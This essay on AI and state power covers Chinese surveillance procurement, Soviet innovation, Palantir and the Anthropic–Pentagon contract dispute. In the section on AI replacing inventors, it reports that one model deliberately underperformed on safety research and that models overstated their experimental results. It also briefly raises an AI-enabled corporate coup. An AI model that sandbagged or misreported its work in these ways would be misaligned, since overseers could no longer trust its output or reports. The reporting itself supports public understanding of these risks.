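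When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, security purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more unrest might have been buying more anyway, perhaps because they were growing faster, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to predict. If people are already protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers in one city, but it should affect what software the police order months later only through its effect on the protest. This method gave a larger estimate, about 0.35 to 0.38, which is probably too high. It divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random seeds, the median estimate was 0.24.

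The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of this technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places. But the estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise, and in some versions it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

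A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. Years before anyone had robot soldiers, local governments were replacing some of the patrol officers they had relied on for control.

The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues tracked them before and after their first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest. Over two years, a contract led to about ten extra software products, an increase of nearly 49%, about half of them for commercial customers. A shop can recognise returning customers with much the same program that police use to find a face in a crowd, and police work can give a company millions of faces to train that program on. Companies that won these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than those whose first contracts came from other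 public bodies in places with similar unrest.

That second comparison matters because companies that win any government contract may be better connected than those that don't. It also supports the result on software, but less firmly. Adjusting for company size and contract value cut the advantage of security contracts from about ten products to four, and in one version of the test the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Some drop is natural, since a large contract is one way the state helps a company.

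Beraja and colleagues do not claim that facial recognition is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They describe most of the new products as small inventions. They could not tell whether the police contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI or from other fields. If the contracts did, Chinese invention as a whole may have gained much less than the facial-recognition companies did.

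*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding abroad. It covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. Their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. That does not prove that surveillance AI caused the decline, because a frightened government may buy it and weaken the courts for the same reason.

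The legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, question whether the Chinese state simply commands its companies. They found that government investors usually hold minority stakes and that local officials attract companies with subsidies more than orders. Contracts restrict what companies may do with government data, so many train their products on public, synthetic or private data instead. If they are right, police data explains less of the extra software than it might seem to, and money and experience explain more. But they studied documents and did not try to measure outcomes, so their work does not disprove the count of new products.

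Neither the Chinese state nor its suppliers can do everything they want. A government that relies on AI to watch its citizens depends on whoever can supply the equipment. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports that a Chinese company struggled to develop predictive surveillance while American restrictions were in place.

### The Soviet record

A state may support inventors for ten years and still stifle them over fifty. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central authorities are good at catching up with existing technology but bad at exploring what nobody has tried. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that its economy would overtake the American one. Instead, it collapsed just as the computer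 revolution took off.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to build a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. Zelenograd had capable scientists, but officials in Moscow directed the work. In California, engineers moved between start-ups that were trying different things at once. Frey explains the difference with Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Planners could run a standardised factory, but when the technology was uncertain they had nothing to compare a laboratory with, so they could not tell whether a project was failing because the idea was bad or because the manager was lazy.

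In the late 1960s Soviet officials decided to standardise on copies of IBM's System/360 computers, which was a reasonable way to catch up but meant following IBM. A government that restricts a tool because it fears how people might use it also loses the tool's other uses. The Soviet state kept photocopiers under lock and key because dissidents might use them, and so denied its own researchers an ordinary office machine.

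But Soviet rockets are evidence against a simple version of the argument. Beraja and colleagues mention Soviet aerospace as an earlier case of a regime and its inventors strengthening each other. A planner who wants a missile to fly 8,000 kilometres can tell when the engineers have succeeded, but nobody in 1970 could have written a similar specification for the personal computer industry. Facial recognition is more like the missile, since the police can test whether a program finds the right face. Central control may therefore do little harm to the inventions a ruler most wants, even if it ruins much of the rest of the economy.

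Frey's contrast also needs some adjustment on the American side, because Silicon Valley had the Pentagon as a customer. But it had no single planner. American agencies bought from competing companies, and a frustrated engineer could leave to start a new one. Antitrust law, which limits monopolies, also helped. Frey credits it with making IBM sell software separately from its machines and with breaking up AT&T before the commercial internet began.

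He thinks China is repeating the Soviet mistake by favouring politically reliable companies for licences, credit and contracts, while officials chase crude targets such as the number of patents. He names the AI company DeepSeek as an innovative firm that lacks strong political connections. So far Chinese AI has not stagnated as his argument suggests, since its best models are only months behind the American ones.

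Even if stagnation does come, it checks a government slowly. The Soviet state lasted about seventy years. Its leaders also cared about being behind in computers partly because they were competing with the United States, and a world state would have no such competitor.

### Could AI replace free inventors?

A government that could get its research from AI would have less need to satisfy human inventors, who can emigrate, found rival companies or ask for freedom of speech. Frey doubts that AI could take over inventors' work soon, because language models tend towards the consensus in the texts they learn from. He imagines a model from 1633, which would reproduce the view that the Sun goes round the Earth.

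Some of his evidence was already out of date. He says that large language models scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning, but OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% in December 2024, nine months before his article appeared. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, which a system that could only repeat accepted opinion would not have done.

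Unlike a mathematician checking a proof, though, a researcher trying to improve AI has to choose experiments and judge uncertain results. Evidence from 2026 on how much AI contributes to this research is mixed. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

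*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a more direct test. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. The models also overstated their results. Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers who exaggerated their output. A minister with a thousand AI laboratories would need an independent way to check which of them had discovered anything.

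AIs that do research might not be fully obedient either. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had quietly done worse work on some safety research than on matched tasks that staff described as ordinary research. It completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety research, compared with 16% on the matched tasks, apparently because of ethical doubts. A dictator might worry about this behaviour more than OpenAI does, but could also try to train the model out of it.

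If these faults are temporary, AI could remove much of the weakness that Frey describes. A state could run many competing lines of research without letting anyone start a company. It would still have to accept discoveries that embarrassed it and learn what people outside the laboratory need, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought planners lacked. But a ruler who only wants better cameras, drones and code-breaking could get them without doing much of either. Inventors would then lose their bargaining power with the state well before a planner could run a whole economy.

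### Palantir's position

Democracies also buy surveillance technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market for it as evidence that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian states. The paper adds that AI greatly reduces the labour mass surveillance requires.

Palantir belongs to this market, although it objects to the word "surveillance". Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded it in 2003, and the CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, was an early backer. Thiel calls himself a libertarian, and in his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian* he hoped new technology would let people escape politics altogether. Palantir's software links an agency's separate databases so an analyst can search phone records, bank transfers and visa applications together. In 2024 governments provided 55% of its revenue.

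In 2016 Palantir sued the US Army for failing to consider commercial software for an intelligence system, and won. The Army became a major customer, and in August 2025 it signed an agreement allowing it to spend up to $10 billion over ten years. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports migrants, ordered a $30 million system from Palantir called ImmigrationOS to help it choose people for deportation and track their departure. Palantir also leads a contract worth up to £330 million to connect health service data in England.

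Critics say Palantir makes abuses easier. Amnesty International said in 2020 that the company's immigration work created a high risk of contributing to human rights violations. In May 2025, thirteen former employees published a letter accusing the company of abandoning its founding principles by working with the Trump administration.

Palantir replies that it does not collect or sell personal data, and that its customers decide how to use the data they already hold. It says its software protects civil liberties because administrators can limit each user to certain records and the system logs every search. These controls are an advantage over a shared spreadsheet, which anyone in the office can copy without leaving a trace.

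But a log helps only if someone independent reads it and can act on it. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that a security team at the bank JPMorgan Chase had used Palantir's software to monitor employees' emails, browsing and locations, and that this ended after senior executives learned that the team was watching them too. Logs can catch a police officer who looks up a former girlfriend, but they don't protect anyone from a search for dissidents ordered by the officer's superiors, which is the case Douthat was asking Thiel about. Searching separate databases also used to take a lot of work, which gave people some privacy that the law didn't guarantee.

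### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic tried to set contractual limits for a government customer. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published. A partnership with Palantir helped bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

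That autumn the department approached the company about putting Claude on an internal platform, GenAI.mil. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the department objected to terms banning the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and wanted wording that allowed "all lawful uses".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. MeriTalk reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 3 March Hegseth determined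 that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant "supply chain risk", and three days later officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Because the department had relied on two legal powers, Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the government's ban while the case proceeds | |
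| April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| August | Lin rules against the Pentagon, calling its action "illegal and baseless" | |
| September | | The judges uphold the other designation by two votes to one |
| October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In April the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. For the time being, Anthropic could not supply the Defense Department but could still work with other agencies.

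In the San Francisco case, the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic would have back-door access to Claude inside national security systems. Its remaining reason was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had told the press. Lin did not accept this. But in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

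The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling supports restrictions on defence contractors as well as on the department. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the restrictions on Pentagon work require.

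### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The best argument for the government is that it is accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither can vote out Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration that filed a brief supporting it, says a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander also does not want to discover during an operation that the supplier reads a contract clause more strictly than the army's lawyers do.

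Anthropic argues mainly that the government punished it for disagreeing by shutting it out, and that this threatens every federal contractor whose views officials dislike (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In its October petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also says the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

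The accountability argument fully justifies the department in buying from somebody else. It less clearly justifies the designation, which also affects other companies' choices. The government can answer that a contractor's system that used Claude would bring the same restrictions back into military work. But it could have ruled out such systems in particular contracts, where a company would lose only the business it had declined.

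Much also depends on the word "lawful", because a promise to obey the law is weakest where the law is older than the technology. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, because officials believe the law allows it. AI could let analysts use such data to follow millions of people, rather than the few they could follow by hand, even though Congress has never voted to allow this.

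The dispute also tests whether contract terms can stop a government from misusing AI, a safeguard against AI-enabled coups. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the department as a customer. If the department can replace Claude with a model whose maker accepts "all lawful uses", the terms keep Anthropic from taking part in misuse but do not protect the public from it. They would have more effect if several leading suppliers insisted on the same limits, though the government could then reasonably complain that a few companies were making its policy.

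### Inventors with power of their own

That complaint raises a wider problem, because inventors who are expected to check the state may want to escape control themselves. In his 2009 essay Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." The fellows of Salomon's House kept inventions from their own government, and a company leader with far better AI than the army could go further and attempt a coup.

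Private decisions have already affected a war. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Anyone who approves of Anthropic's refusal but condemns Musk's, or the reverse, needs a reason other than which side they support.

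Leading AI companies also have a lot of economic power. *China's AI Policies*, which compares China with the United States, reports that in September 2026 the ten largest listed American companies all had a major stake in large-scale AI and together made up over 35% of the value of all listed companies. Frey adds that established American firms have lobbied for rules that protect them from newcomers. Boards of directors do not always have much control over these companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

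One answer is that refusing to help is a smaller power than giving orders. Anthropic did not tell the army whom to fight, and the army could look for another supplier. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, so Musk's refusal came much closer to a decision about the war. On this view, an inventor's veto is tolerable only while customers have alternatives, because otherwise it becomes a kind of governing. Competition law therefore helps protect the public from inventors, as well as helping inventors compete with one another.

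Competition is not enough to restrain suppliers when they all want the same thing, or when one of them uses its best AI in secret. Anyone who wants inventors to restrain the state therefore also needs inspectors, courts and legislatures that can restrain inventors in those cases. Neither side should be able to disable the other, so a government should not have the power to ruin a company for refusing a contract, nor a company the power to switch off an army without warning.

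Congress could settle much of the Anthropic dispute by deciding by law when the government may use AI for domestic surveillance and how much human control a weapon needs. That would answer the objection that a private company is setting the terms of war. The law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the department could not avoid the limits by changing supplier.
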